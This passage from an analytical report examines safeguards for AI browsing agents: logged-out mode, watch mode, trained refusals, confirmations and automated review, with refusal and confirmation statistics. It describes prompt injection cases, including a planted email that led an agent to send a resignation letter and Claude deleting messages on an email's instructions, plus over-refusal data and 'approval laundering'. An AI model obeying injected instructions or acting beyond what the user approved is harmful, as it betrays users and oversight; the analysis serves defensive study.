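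Keeping the agent logged out of the user's accounts protected the user even when an attack succeeded. A malicious page might persuade the agent to look for bank statements in the user's email, but the mail site would require a password. The protection did not depend on recognizing the attack or listing the right sites. But an attacker could still bias the agent's research or obtain personal details the user had included in the request.

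Users had to select logged-out mode, which OpenAI recommended for any task that didn't need signed-in access. For tasks that required an account, the user could sign the agent in to particular sites, so that a task involving the electricity company did not also give the agent access to the bank.

The cloud browser has separate cookies, so it also starts signed out of the user's accounts, but its sign-ins persist for later tasks until they expire. MacStories' reviewer signed in to two sites from an iPhone and found that the cloud browser could then use both accounts from a Mac. A user who signs in to a new service every week gradually loses the protection of a signed-out browser, unless they clear the cookies in the settings. For example, a task unrelated to banking may run in a browser that is still signed in to the user's bank.

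### Willison's objection and OpenAI's reply

When Atlas launched on 21 October 2025, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that its main defence against prompt injection seemed to be a user who carefully watched the agent at all times. The next day, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, published a longer account of the defences. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) quoted the account and tested watch mode by switching to another application while the agent used the code-sharing site GitHub, and again while it used an online banking site. The agent continued to work on both sites.

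The GitHub result means little, because OpenAI had not named such sites as sensitive. The bank result is more troubling, because the agent continued on a banking site while the user was looking at something else. The bank may have been missing from OpenAI's list, or Atlas may have checked only which tab was in front, so that switching to another application didn't count as leaving. The second explanation is consistent with Stuckey's description, in which the agent pauses when the user moves away from the tab. This was one person's test in the first days of the product, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem later.

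Stuckey replied with a list of defences that do not need an attentive user. OpenAI had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, tested it with red teams, built systems to detect and block attacks, and prioritized responding rapidly to new attack campaigns. Willison added a note to his original post that Stuckey had provided the explanation he had asked for. He particularly liked two of the measures, logged-out mode and the rapid response systems, the latter because OpenAI can look for new attacks across all its users.

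But he remained sceptical of browsing agents as a category. In application security, he argued, stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade, because a determined attacker will look for the remaining 1%. He also thought it unfair to make users decide when a signed-in agent is safe. OpenAI advised them to use signed-in mode for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, so they must judge both the task and the site.

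An early attack on Atlas shows that supervision can fail even when the user is diligent. Fortune (2025) reported that a user had exploited the browser's clipboard with buttons that contained hidden copy commands. The copied text need not appear on the page, so someone watching the tab could easily miss it. A week after the launch, OpenAI gave agent tasks a clipboard separate from the user's, which limits the damage whether or not anybody is watching.

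OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a more ambitious defence, in which the company trained a model to attack its own agent. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator predicts how the agent would respond. The attacker then revises the injection based on the agent's reasoning and actions, and repeats this several times before producing a final attack. OpenAI uses the successful attacks to train the agent and improve the safeguards around it.

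In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI used this attack to strengthen Atlas and gave all users a newly trained version of the agent. The company published no success rates from before and after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It also wrote that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and it continued to recommend logged-out mode.

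Willison's first objection therefore understated OpenAI's work on the model and its monitors, but he was right about the controls for signed-in accounts. Users had to choose the right mode, read the confirmations and pay attention on sensitive sites, and in his test the software did not make them pay attention.

### Whether users watch

OpenAI compared watching an agent on a bank's website to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. Willison had used much the same comparison for watch mode. OpenAI's published evaluations of Operator and ChatGPT agent don't show whether people actually keep watch. They measure how often the agents refused tasks or asked for confirmation, but not how often users left a sensitive site or stopped an error in time. Willison's test doesn't show this either, because it concerned whether the product detected his absence.

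The way companies present these products gives some reason to doubt that users will supervise them closely. When it introduced watch mode, OpenAI also invited Operator's users to run several tasks at once, such as ordering a mug while booking a campsite. Those sites may not have been sensitive, but a user running several tasks can't easily supervise any of them. Willison also found the Atlas agent tedious to watch, and compared it to a person using a mouse for the first time.

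Google's advice on supervision can also be hard to follow. Google calls monitoring the most important protection when using auto browse, and tells users to be especially watchful on financial, legal and medical sites. But in July 2026 it allowed subscribers to its most expensive plan to run up to 200 multi-step tasks a day, some of them at the same time. If each task took three minutes, watching 200 of them one after another would take ten hours.

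Longer tasks make supervision even less realistic. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) notes that automated tasks in Atlas tended to stop after a few minutes, whereas OpenAI promises that ChatGPT Work can work on a project for hours. A user might watch an agent on a bank's website for a few minutes but is unlikely to watch it for a whole afternoon.

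## Tasks the agent is trained to refuse

Unlike watch mode and permission requests, a trained refusal does not depend on the user paying attention. If a user asks an agent to move money between two bank accounts and the model declines, the transfer does not happen, even if the user would have approved it or is away from the computer. Refusals are less certain than blocked sites. OpenAI's published refusal rates for its 2025 agents range from 89% to 100%, depending on the agent and the kind of task.

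### From a risk policy to a trained refusal

OpenAI first graded tasks and actions by severity and reversibility. It allowed a task if confirmation before one risky step made the danger tolerable, and ruled out the whole task if the risk was too great.

Operator would probably need only the user's confirmation to pay an electricity bill by card, because the sum is modest and the card company may be able to reverse the charge. It was supposed to refuse bank transfers, which can be much larger and are often hard to recover.

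The company then has to turn its written policy into training examples, because the policy alone doesn't change how the model behaves. OpenAI hasn't published its examples, but in its safety report for the o3 version of Operator, it described datasets that teach the model "our decision boundaries on confirmations and refusals" (OpenAI, 2025). The examples need to cover both sides of a boundary. For instance, they might teach the model to fill in the form and ask for approval when a user wants to pay the utility with a saved card, but to decline when the user wants to send the utility the same sum by bank transfer. Training makes the desired response more likely in each case.

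OpenAI used the same data to teach both versions of Operator to refuse harmful browsing tasks. The o3 version also inherited o3's safety training as a chat model, which OpenAI evidently did not consider enough. Besides refusing to explain how to make a dangerous chemical, as a chat model does, a browsing agent has to learn not to order one.

Finally, the company measures recall by running the model on requests it should refuse and counting the refusals. In the test of harmful tasks for the first Operator, OpenAI put some harmful requests at the start of the conversation and others in the middle. The later position matters because a user might begin with ordinary shopping and then ask for something illegal.

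OpenAI did not report how often Operator refused these tasks before the training, although it gave such a baseline for prompt injection. It's therefore unclear how much the training raised the refusal rate.

### Why a trained refusal can fail

Code can enforce a much stricter limit. One sample program that OpenAI currently offers to developers lets the model take screenshots and left-click on a single control, and rejects every other action. The program won't carry out a bank transfer, no matter how often the model proposes one.

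A model trained to refuse a task has to recognize each new request as similar to the examples it learned from. "Transfer $2,000 to this account" is easy to recognize. "Finish the form in the open tab" is harder, since the model has to recognize from the screenshot that the form makes a transfer. Each step may also look harmless on its own, because an agent might sign in, choose a payee and type an amount for a permitted payment too.

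OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report for the GPT-5 models that training focused on refusals can be brittle when the user's intent is obscured. The company was moving its chat models from a simple choice between helping and refusing towards giving as much help as is safe. An agent can similarly prepare a payment and leave the last step to the user, which is closer to a confirmation or a takeover than to a refusal.

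A determined user can also try again. Suppose a model fails to refuse a certain kind of request 11% of the time, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries five times has a 44% chance of getting past the refusal at least once. If the model fails only 2% of the time, the chance is about 10%. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that has refused a request will often refuse the same wording again, which lowers the chance, but a user who learns from each refusal and changes the wording may have a higher chance than these figures.

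Limits on use help prevent harmful tasks. OpenAI listed rate limits among Operator's protections against them, along with human and automated review for fraud. OpenAI later said that Plus subscribers could make only 40 ChatGPT agent requests a month, but it presented this as a usage allowance, not a safeguard.

### What OpenAI's agents refused

The refused tasks changed somewhat between the first Operator and ChatGPT agent.

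| Task | Operator, January 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfers | Refused | Refused |
| Buying or selling stocks | Refused | Not named separately |
| Gambling | Not named | Refused |
| Buying regulated goods | Refused | Refused |
| High-stakes decisions, such as those about jobs | Refused | Refused when based on highly sensitive personal data |
| Searching for sensitive personal data | Refused | Refused |
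| Ordinary purchases | Allowed after confirmation | Allowed after confirmation |

ChatGPT agent probably wouldn't trade stocks, even though the July list doesn't mention stock trading. OpenAI excluded "certain financial activities with elevated consequences," such as account transfers, and a stock trade would fit that description.

The rule about decisions appears to have become narrower. In January, OpenAI described the decisions the agent should refuse simply as high-stakes. By July, OpenAI was testing whether the agent refused to make decisions about housing, employment or credit on the basis of highly sensitive personal data. An agent that ranked job applicants by their medical history would break both versions of the rule, but ranking them by years of experience might break only the earlier one.

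The table includes tasks with two different kinds of risk. Most people who want to transfer money between accounts have a legitimate purpose, so the main danger is that the agent gets the amount or the recipient wrong. Someone who orders a controlled chemical may intend to cause harm. Making the agent more accurate removes much of the reason to refuse transfers, but it also makes chemical orders easier to complete.

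OpenAI hinted that some of these refusals were temporary, writing that it had decided on them "in this early stage". It did not say which it expected to drop.

Operator still needed to refuse some tasks despite its limited ability. In a test of the model without safeguards, OpenAI asked it to sign in to a DNA supplier's site and start an order. The model reached the page for uploading the sequences in all ten attempts, though its trouble with random-looking strings would have made a real order difficult.

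### How often the agents refused

OpenAI published these rates in three reports between January and July 2025.

| Test | First Operator | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk tasks: banking transactions and high-stakes decisions | 94% | – | – |
| High-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Illicit activities | 97% | 100% | – |
| Transactions in regulated goods | 97% | 100% | – |
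| Disallowed financial tasks, such as gambling | – | – | 97% |
| Searches for sensitive personal data | 100% | 100% | – |
| Privacy-invasive tasks | – | – | 98.5% |

A dash means OpenAI gave no figure for that agent on that test. Some tests look similar but cover different things. For instance, the 97% for gambling and other disallowed financial tasks doesn't show that ChatGPT agent was worse than the o3 Operator at refusing regulated goods.

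The 94% and 92% for the first Operator aren't directly comparable either. OpenAI's January figure of 94% came from a synthetic set of requests that covered both banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, while its July figure of 92% covered only high-stakes financial tasks. The same model could produce both figures if, for example, half of the January requests concerned banking and it refused 92% of those and 96% of the others. OpenAI may also have written new banking requests for the July report. So the two figures aren't evidence that Operator became worse at refusing between January and July.

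The comparison between the o3 Operator's 98% refusal rate and ChatGPT agent's 89% is better, because OpenAI reported them side by side for the same test. Out of 1,000 similar high-stakes financial requests, the o3 Operator would fail to refuse about 20 and ChatGPT agent about 110, more than five times as many. The first Operator would fail to refuse about 80, so ChatGPT agent, the newest of the three, had the lowest refusal rate on the tasks where OpenAI considered mistakes most expensive.

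OpenAI did not give the size of the test set, so it is hard to know how seriously to take the gap. With 100 requests, the gap would be 11 failures against 2, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. With 50 requests, it would be 5 or 6 failures against 1, which could easily be due to chance.

If the decline was real, its cause is unknown. ChatGPT agent was a new model that also had a text browser and a terminal, and OpenAI may have trained it on a different balance of examples. OpenAI published the lower rate without comment. In its launch post, it described the same behaviour without giving a rate, writing that ChatGPT was "trained to actively refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers". Someone who read only the post could reasonably have taken this for a firm prohibition.

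Even when the agent failed to refuse a transfer, the money might not move. The agent still had to navigate the bank's website, and it was supposed to ask for confirmation before completing any financial transaction, which it did in every case OpenAI tested. Watch mode should also have been active on a signed-in bank account. Neither confirmation nor watch mode stops a dishonest user, so a failure to refuse matters most when the user is taking money from someone else's account.

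For decisions about housing, jobs and credit, OpenAI reported only that ChatGPT agent passed 10 out of 10 manual tests. This is weak evidence, because a model that failed one time in ten would still pass ten tests in a row about 35% of the time.

### Needless refusals

Refusal rates on harmful tasks mean little without the rate of needless refusals, because a model that refused everything would refuse every harmful task and still be useless. OpenAI found that on a set of harmless browsing tasks, the first Operator refused 30% and the o3 version refused 13%.

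Needless refusals are probably less common in ordinary use than these rates suggest. OpenAI did not describe the harmless tasks, but testers usually choose requests that resemble forbidden ones, because testing an agent on something like looking up the weather reveals little. For an agent that refuses bank transfers, a good test would be asking it to check whether last month's electricity payment has left the account. A user who only orders groceries would meet needless refusals less often.

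The first Operator was also very cautious in conversation. On a standard set of ChatGPT prompts, it complied with only 55% of the harmless ones, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. OpenAI said it had deliberately tuned the refusals to be especially cautious for the first release.

The o3 version's needless refusals fell by more than half, while its refusals of illicit activities and regulated goods rose from 97% to 100%. OpenAI had reused the same training data on a stronger model, so both improvements most likely came from the stronger model being better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

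OpenAI did not publish a rate of needless refusals on browsing tasks for ChatGPT agent. The agent's lower refusal rate on financial tasks may have been a side effect of a greater willingness to help. However, on a test of social bias, it scored lower than o3 on questions that contained enough information to answer, and OpenAI attributed this largely to mistaken refusals. The agent may therefore have refused too much in one area and too little in another, though the bias test uses multiple-choice questions, which are very different from tasks on a bank's website.

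### Tests that involved outsiders

OpenAI chose the requests, ran the tests and graded the answers behind all of these refusal rates. But before launching Operator, it also asked outside testers to look for ways around the refusals and for prompt injections. The testers lived in twenty countries and spoke about two dozen languages between them.

OpenAI also told testers to avoid requests that could cause real harm, because a tester who got past a refusal on the live web could actually buy a dangerous chemical. Some testers built mock websites, databases and emails instead. OpenAI acknowledged that the findings might therefore miss the worst real-world cases. It used them to add safeguards but did not publish how often testers got past a refusal.

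OpenAI focused its human red teaming of ChatGPT agent on biological risk and prompt injection. Testing for these risks doesn't directly show whether the agent refuses to make a bank transfer or place a bet.

OpenAI also used StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It uses chat prompts rather than browsing tasks, but an agent that gives in to a jailbreak in chat is unlikely to resist it in a browser. The score measures safety against the most effective tenth of the jailbreak techniques for each prompt. In January, OpenAI gave Operator a score of 0.66 and GPT-4o 0.37.

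The May report is misleading on this point. OpenAI listed 0.97 for the o3 Operator and 0.37 for the first Operator, but in January 0.37 was GPT-4o's score and the first Operator's was 0.66, so somebody probably copied the wrong column. The May report also uses a much easier standard, giving the plain share of safe answers instead of the score against the strongest techniques. The o3 version may well have been more resistant, but these two figures don't show by how much.

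In March 2026, OpenAI replaced its StrongREJECT test with a harder one in which the attacker adapts over several turns, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The new test is more realistic because people who want something from a model rarely give up after one message. But it comes from red-teaming exercises, so outsiders can't repeat it by downloading a public benchmark.

### Claude's prohibited actions

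Claude's current ban on purchases is stricter than Anthropic's original rule. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* (2025) reported that when the Chrome extension launched in August 2025, users had to confirm high-risk actions such as publishing content or making purchases.

The list of prohibited actions in Anthropic's permissions guide covers much more than money. Even with the user's permission, Claude may not:

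- make purchases or financial transactions, or execute trades
- give investment or financial advice
- create accounts
- handle sensitive credit card or identity data
- permanently delete emails, files or messages, or empty the trash
- download files from untrusted sources or modify system files
- complete instructions that come from emails or web content

Elsewhere in the guide, Anthropic adds that Claude cannot bypass checks designed to keep out bots.

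Several of these prohibitions match attacks Anthropic had seen in its own tests. In the best-known example, Claude followed instructions in a malicious email and deleted a user's messages. One item on the list now forbids following instructions from an email, and another forbids permanently deleting messages. If Claude mistakes the email for a real request from the user, the second rule should still prevent the deletion.

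The rule on purchases makes the extension less useful. In one launch demonstration, Claude added items to a cart on the food delivery site DoorDash. Claude can presumably still fill the cart, but the user has to place the order. This is a small inconvenience for a single meal, but it means the agent can't reorder office supplies every week unattended.

Read literally, some of the prohibitions would also forbid ordinary work. For example, a ban on following instructions found in emails or web pages would stop Claude from acting when a user writes "do what my manager asks in her latest email", even though the user has explicitly adopted those instructions. It would also stop Claude from filling in a form field labeled "enter your date of birth". Claude has to decide whether the user wants the instruction carried out, so this prohibition is more a reminder to be suspicious than a fixed rule.

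The line between tasks Claude refuses and actions that need permission is also unclear. Claude may download a file if the user agrees, but not from an untrusted source. It may enter potentially sensitive information into a page with permission, but may not handle sensitive credit card data. The guide gives no test for whether a source is trusted or data is too sensitive.

### Whether training, a prompt or code enforces Claude's list

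Anthropic writes that Claude is "prohibited" from these actions and, elsewhere, that it "cannot" take some of them. This wording doesn't specify whether the prohibition is a trained refusal, an instruction in the system prompt, a check in the extension's code or a mixture of these.

For some of these items, a model must be deciding what to refuse, either Claude itself or another model that checks its actions. Investment advice is text that Claude writes, so blocking it in code would require software that understood the text. Code would also have trouble recognizing a permanent deletion, because the same button may move a message to the trash on one site and destroy it on another. Telling whether an instruction came from a web page or from the user requires understanding meaning too.

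According to Anthropic, the prohibitions apply even in "Skip all approvals" mode, which has no automated check. If that is accurate, Claude must be following most of them because of its training or system prompt. Simple code could still enforce a few, such as the ban on modifying system files, if the browser gives Claude no way to reach those files.

The available evidence doesn't show whether the refusals come from training or from a system prompt. This matters because Anthropic could add a rule to a prompt in an afternoon, while retraining takes much longer. A rule that exists only in the extension's prompt would also be missing when other software runs the same model.

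In either case, the prohibition is a tendency and can fail, as OpenAI's refusals can. It's probably most reliable in the default "Automatically approve" mode, where an automated review of each action could catch a purchase that Claude should have declined. "Skip all approvals" has no such review, so the prohibition depends on the model alone. The permissions guide gives no failure rate for either mode, but it advises users to stay close when the work involves money or important files, which suggests the company hasn't ruled out Claude spending the money or destroying the files.

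### From refusal to confirmation at OpenAI

While Anthropic was replacing a confirmation requirement with a prohibition, OpenAI seems to have done the opposite. Under its 2026 instructions, agents ask the user to confirm financial transactions.

Before GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, OpenAI's models learned a single policy during training on when to ask for confirmation of risky actions. GPT-5.4 instead learned to follow a policy given in the system prompt, along with any additional rules from the developer, so OpenAI can change which actions need approval without retraining the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describe the same arrangement for those models.

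All three reports include a test of whether the model asks before making a financial transaction, but none lists a separate test of whether it refuses a bank transfer. OpenAI had reported that refusal test for each of its three agents in 2025. The newer models therefore have no published figure to compare with ChatGPT agent's 89%, and these reports don't show whether those models refuse transfers more often, less often or not at all.

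A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's guide for developers, OpenAI's *Computer use*, sorts risky actions by how much the user has to be involved:

| What the agent should do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hand the step to the user | Final step of a password change; getting past a browser's security warning or a paywall |
| Always ask immediately before acting | Financial transactions; deleting data; medical-care actions; solving a CAPTCHA |
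| Go ahead if the user's request already allowed it | Signing in to a site the user named; uploading files |

OpenAI's guide has no category for tasks that the agent should refuse. An agent following it may delete data or solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) after the user agrees, whereas Claude's extension is supposed to never permanently delete data or complete bot checks.

OpenAI's and Google's products ask for the user's approval to spend money instead of refusing to do it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's desktop app asks for confirmation before purchases, deletions, messages and changes to account permissions. In the cloud browser, OpenAI requires confirmation of bookings and payments. Google's auto browse asks the user to confirm or complete a purchase.

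ChatGPT may still refuse bank transfers. In July 2025, OpenAI treated purchases and transfers differently, so ChatGPT agent was supposed to confirm financial transactions but refuse account transfers. The word "payment" in the current help page could likewise cover purchases but not transfers. OpenAI also warns that the cloud browser may not support a transaction step and that ChatGPT "may restrict an action", but doesn't say which actions.

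Still, the old prohibition no longer appears where one would expect it. The developer guide lists financial transactions with no exception for transfers, and the help pages for the new products don't name any category of tasks that the agent refuses. OpenAI may still train its models to refuse transfers while no longer telling users, but it probably now relies mainly on confirmation for legal but risky financial tasks.

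Models still refuse plainly illegal requests. OpenAI continues to test whether its models produce disallowed content, using conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. On requests about nonviolent illegal behaviour, GPT-5.4 avoided an unsafe answer in 100% of cases, and the three GPT-5.6 models did so in 98.7% to 99.3%, according to OpenAI. These tests cover what the model writes and do not directly measure whether an agent would place an illegal order, which OpenAI had tested separately for Operator.

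OpenAI also offers a way to use ChatGPT with bank accounts that doesn't depend on a refusal. Gadget Review's *ChatGPT Wants Access To Your Bank Account* describes a feature that connects ChatGPT to a user's accounts through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks. The connection is read-only, so ChatGPT can analyse spending but cannot move money. A user who only wants to know whether the electricity bill has been paid would be safer with this connection than with an agent signed in to the bank's website, because the agent could make a transfer if it failed to refuse.

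## Actions the user must approve or perform

A refusal leaves the whole task undone, even if only one step is risky. A company can instead let the agent do everything before the risky step and then ask the user to approve that step (a confirmation) or perform it (a takeover). Both depend on the agent recognizing the risky step, and a confirmation also depends on the user reading the request.

### One purchase in Operator and in Chrome

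Suppose a user asks Operator to buy a pair of running shoes. Operator searches the shop and adds a pair to the cart without asking, because the user can easily reverse these steps. It asks the user to take over to sign in, enter card details and solve CAPTCHAs. OpenAI said that Operator did not collect or take screenshots of what the user typed during a takeover. After regaining control, Operator asks whether to submit the order and is supposed to do so only after the user agrees.

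Chrome's agent can sign in without the user taking over if the user lets it use Google Password Manager, which doesn't share the password with the model. Google says the agent may ask the user to take over to make a final payment, accept terms of service or create an account. For several other actions, including sending messages, changing the user's data, scheduling events and submitting web forms, the agent aims to ask for confirmation instead.

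A checkout page fits both lists, since it is a web form and completes a payment. Google's blog posts don't make clear which rule applies. Parker writes that before a purchase the agent will try either to get permission or to have the user complete the step, and Tabriz also mentions both. But the illustrations in the two posts show only takeovers, one for a T-shirt order and one for an Expedia booking, so most users are probably asked to take over when it's time to pay.

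The difference between a confirmation and a takeover matters if the agent has chosen the wrong size. A user who confirms an order may read only the agent's description of it, while a user who takes over has to go to the shop's order page and press the button there. A takeover also ensures that the user approves the action that happens. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on the design of approval requests, cites research by Wang on "approval laundering", in which the agent carries out a different action from the one the user approved.

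Sign-in takeovers were also meant to keep passwords away from the model, but companies can now do this without involving the user. According to Anthropic, 1Password for Claude fills in the login directly, and Claude never receives the password. Claude can then continue unattended, which is convenient but removes a moment when the user would have looked at the page.

Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, or ask the user to take over a step that it can normally do. Google also holds the user responsible for unexpected purchases.

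### How much confirmations reduced mistakes

Without safeguards, Operator made 13 errors in OpenAI's 100 test tasks, five of them serious or hard to reverse. OpenAI reports a 90% reduction in risk, which it credits mainly to confirmations. If that reduction applied equally to these five errors, Operator would make one such error in about 200 tasks instead of one in 20. Someone who gave it four tasks a day would then encounter one about every seven weeks instead of every five days.

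OpenAI didn't explain how it arrived at the 90% reduction. A confirmation prevents an error only if the agent asks and the user notices the problem. Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, so if confirmations alone produced the reduction, users would have had to catch about 98% of the errors that Operator showed them. OpenAI's report describes no test of how well users noticed errors. OpenAI may have weighted the errors by severity or included some effect from other safeguards.

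Some of the five errors would have been easy to notice, such as the wrong name in an email draft or the wrong dish in an order summary. The wrong date on a medication reminder is harder to notice, because the user has to remember the right one.

OpenAI's examples show that a confirmation request may reveal little. In one, the user asks Operator to delete all emails under the label "GitHub Notifications". Operator replies that it has selected them and is about to delete them, and asks whether to proceed. It doesn't say how many emails it has selected or list any of them. If it had selected the wrong emails, it would probably have asked the same question, because the model that made the mistake also writes it. The user would have to check the screenshot to notice the mistake.

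### How often the agents asked

OpenAI measured confirmation recall, which is how often an agent asked for confirmation when it was required to. Its first test had 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI later published results for three agents.

| OpenAI's report | First Operator | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 92% | – | – |
| May 2025 | 92% | 94% | – |
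| July 2025 | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |

OpenAI used the same test in January and May. In July, both versions of Operator scored one or two percentage points lower than before, so OpenAI had probably changed the tasks or the grading. ChatGPT agent's 91.0% is therefore comparable only with the other July figures. The differences between the three agents are small, and with about 600 tasks, each figure has a margin of error of roughly two points, so chance could explain their ranking.

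OpenAI says the 91.0% recall is an underestimate because a large fraction of the failures were false negatives. This presumably means that the test often marked ChatGPT agent as failing when it had behaved correctly. OpenAI didn't publish a corrected figure, but if half of the recorded failures were mistaken, recall would be 95.5%.

Even an agent with high recall may fail to ask for approval at some point in a task with several risky steps. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT agent to organize a birthday dinner, which involves booking a table, emailing the guests, adding an event to the calendar, ordering a cake and canceling an earlier reservation. If the agent has a 91% chance of asking before each step, and the misses are independent, it will ask all five times in 62% of such tasks (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). At 95.5% recall, the figure is 79%.

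The misses are unlikely to be fully independent. An agent that doesn't recognize that one calendar change needs approval will probably overlook others too, so the misses would fall in fewer tasks. More than 62% but at most 91% of the dinners would then go as intended.

Recall also varied widely between kinds of action. ChatGPT agent asked before completing a financial transaction or editing permissions, such as access to a shared document, in 100.0% of tested cases, and before sending high-stakes communications in 99.9%. The o3 Operator had also asked before every financial transaction in its test. In the birthday example, the agent would almost certainly ask before paying for the cake. It would be more likely to skip the question about the calendar, where a mistake would do less harm.

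OpenAI didn't give the number of cases, so it's hard to know how much to trust a perfect score. The 99.9% must come from at least about 670 trials if each was scored as a pass or a fail, so that test was fairly large. The o3 Operator's result on financial transactions may have come from far fewer, since 607 tasks in 20 categories average about 30 per category. A model that missed 5% of the required confirmations would still complete 30 tasks without a miss about 21% of the time.

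OpenAI also tested by hand whether ChatGPT agent would mistakenly share sensitive data without asking, and the agent passed all eight tasks. More tests would have been useful, because the user can't take back a medical detail once the agent has typed it into a stranger's form.

Recall also doesn't measure how often an agent asks for confirmation needlessly. OpenAI published a rate of needless refusals for Operator, but not one of needless confirmation requests. That rate would matter because people who are asked many pointless questions may stop reading them.

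### Whether users read what they approve

The first complaints about confirmations were that they made the agent less useful. When OpenAI launched Operator, Futurism wrote that having to approve important steps undermined the idea of an agent that acts on the user's behalf. It also quoted a user who found Operator too slow and was annoyed that it sometimes didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to.

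Most data on how users respond to approval requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which asks before it runs commands or changes files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve about 97% of commands if 97% were harmless and useful. Users' settings are stronger evidence that they find approval requests a nuisance. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on the computer.

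Anthropic tested users' attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding task, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment made for the study, so they had none of their own files to lose and may have been less careful than usual. But low stakes don't explain why they got worse during the session, since the stakes stayed the same. Fatigue or habit is a more plausible explanation, unless the testers who reached 50 requests were just the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also published the result as an argument for replacing these requests with its automated review.

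*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied a situation much closer to everyday browsing. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions: 11 were necessary for the participant's goals, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

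Participants who had to decide on every action approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the seven unrequested ones. Some approvals of unrequested actions may have been deliberate. For example, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many people might reasonably want. Without that action, the approval rate for unrequested actions falls to 32%. It's harder to explain this way why 35% let the assistant read private messages unrelated to the assigned task.

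These people did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably in part because Yan described every action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Programmers often see only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 reports, and the request showed a command without making its effect on the files clear in 31. Some reports involved both problems. A question like "Pay $84 to this shop?" is much clearer, so users of browsing agents will probably catch more than 13.6% of serious errors.

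Asking fewer questions didn't clearly make people more careful. Yan gave a second group an automated reviewer that allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the people who answered all 18 questions did. A reduction from 18 to ten may be too small to matter, especially in a session of about eleven minutes.

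A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group without rules. People in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so a user's sense of control is a poor measure of how well a permission system works.

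Smaller studies also suggest that people approve actions to get rid of the permission request. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. If so, it would be a mistake to build a system that learns what users want from their past approvals, because they may have been too tired to read most of what they approved.

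These results make OpenAI's 90% figure look optimistic. If Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should, and users rejected 60% of the bad actions, as Yan's first group did, confirmations would prevent about 55% of the harm. The comparison is rough because Yan's participants judged extra actions, whereas Operator's users would be looking for mistakes in actions they had requested. But for confirmations to prevent 90% of the harm on their own, users would have to be far more attentive than people in any of these studies.

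### Claude's manual and automatic modes

Anthropic has responded by having a model do most of the reviewing. Claude's Chrome extension uses this automatic mode by default. Users can switch to "Manually approve", where they can allow an action once, allow all actions on that website, or deny the action. They can also switch to "Skip all approvals", which removes both the approval requests and the automatic check.

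A change to manual mode may make it less effective. In the extension's older side panel, the user approves a plan before Claude starts. In the newer panel, Anthropic says, Claude asks about individual actions instead. The company found that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Part of this gap probably comes from programmers who reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they have noticed a danger, though even they must have read the plan.

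If the check in automatic mode blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking about every step. Anthropic introduced this approach for programmers in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Automatic mode became the default in Claude Code for new sessions on most subscription plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

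Anthropic has explained the check in most detail for Claude Code. A reviewing model reads the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions. It doesn't see Claude's explanations, which could persuade it to approve a bad action, or the pages and files Claude has read, which could contain an attacker's hidden instructions. It first decides quickly, erring on the side of blocking, and then reasons more carefully about the actions it flagged.

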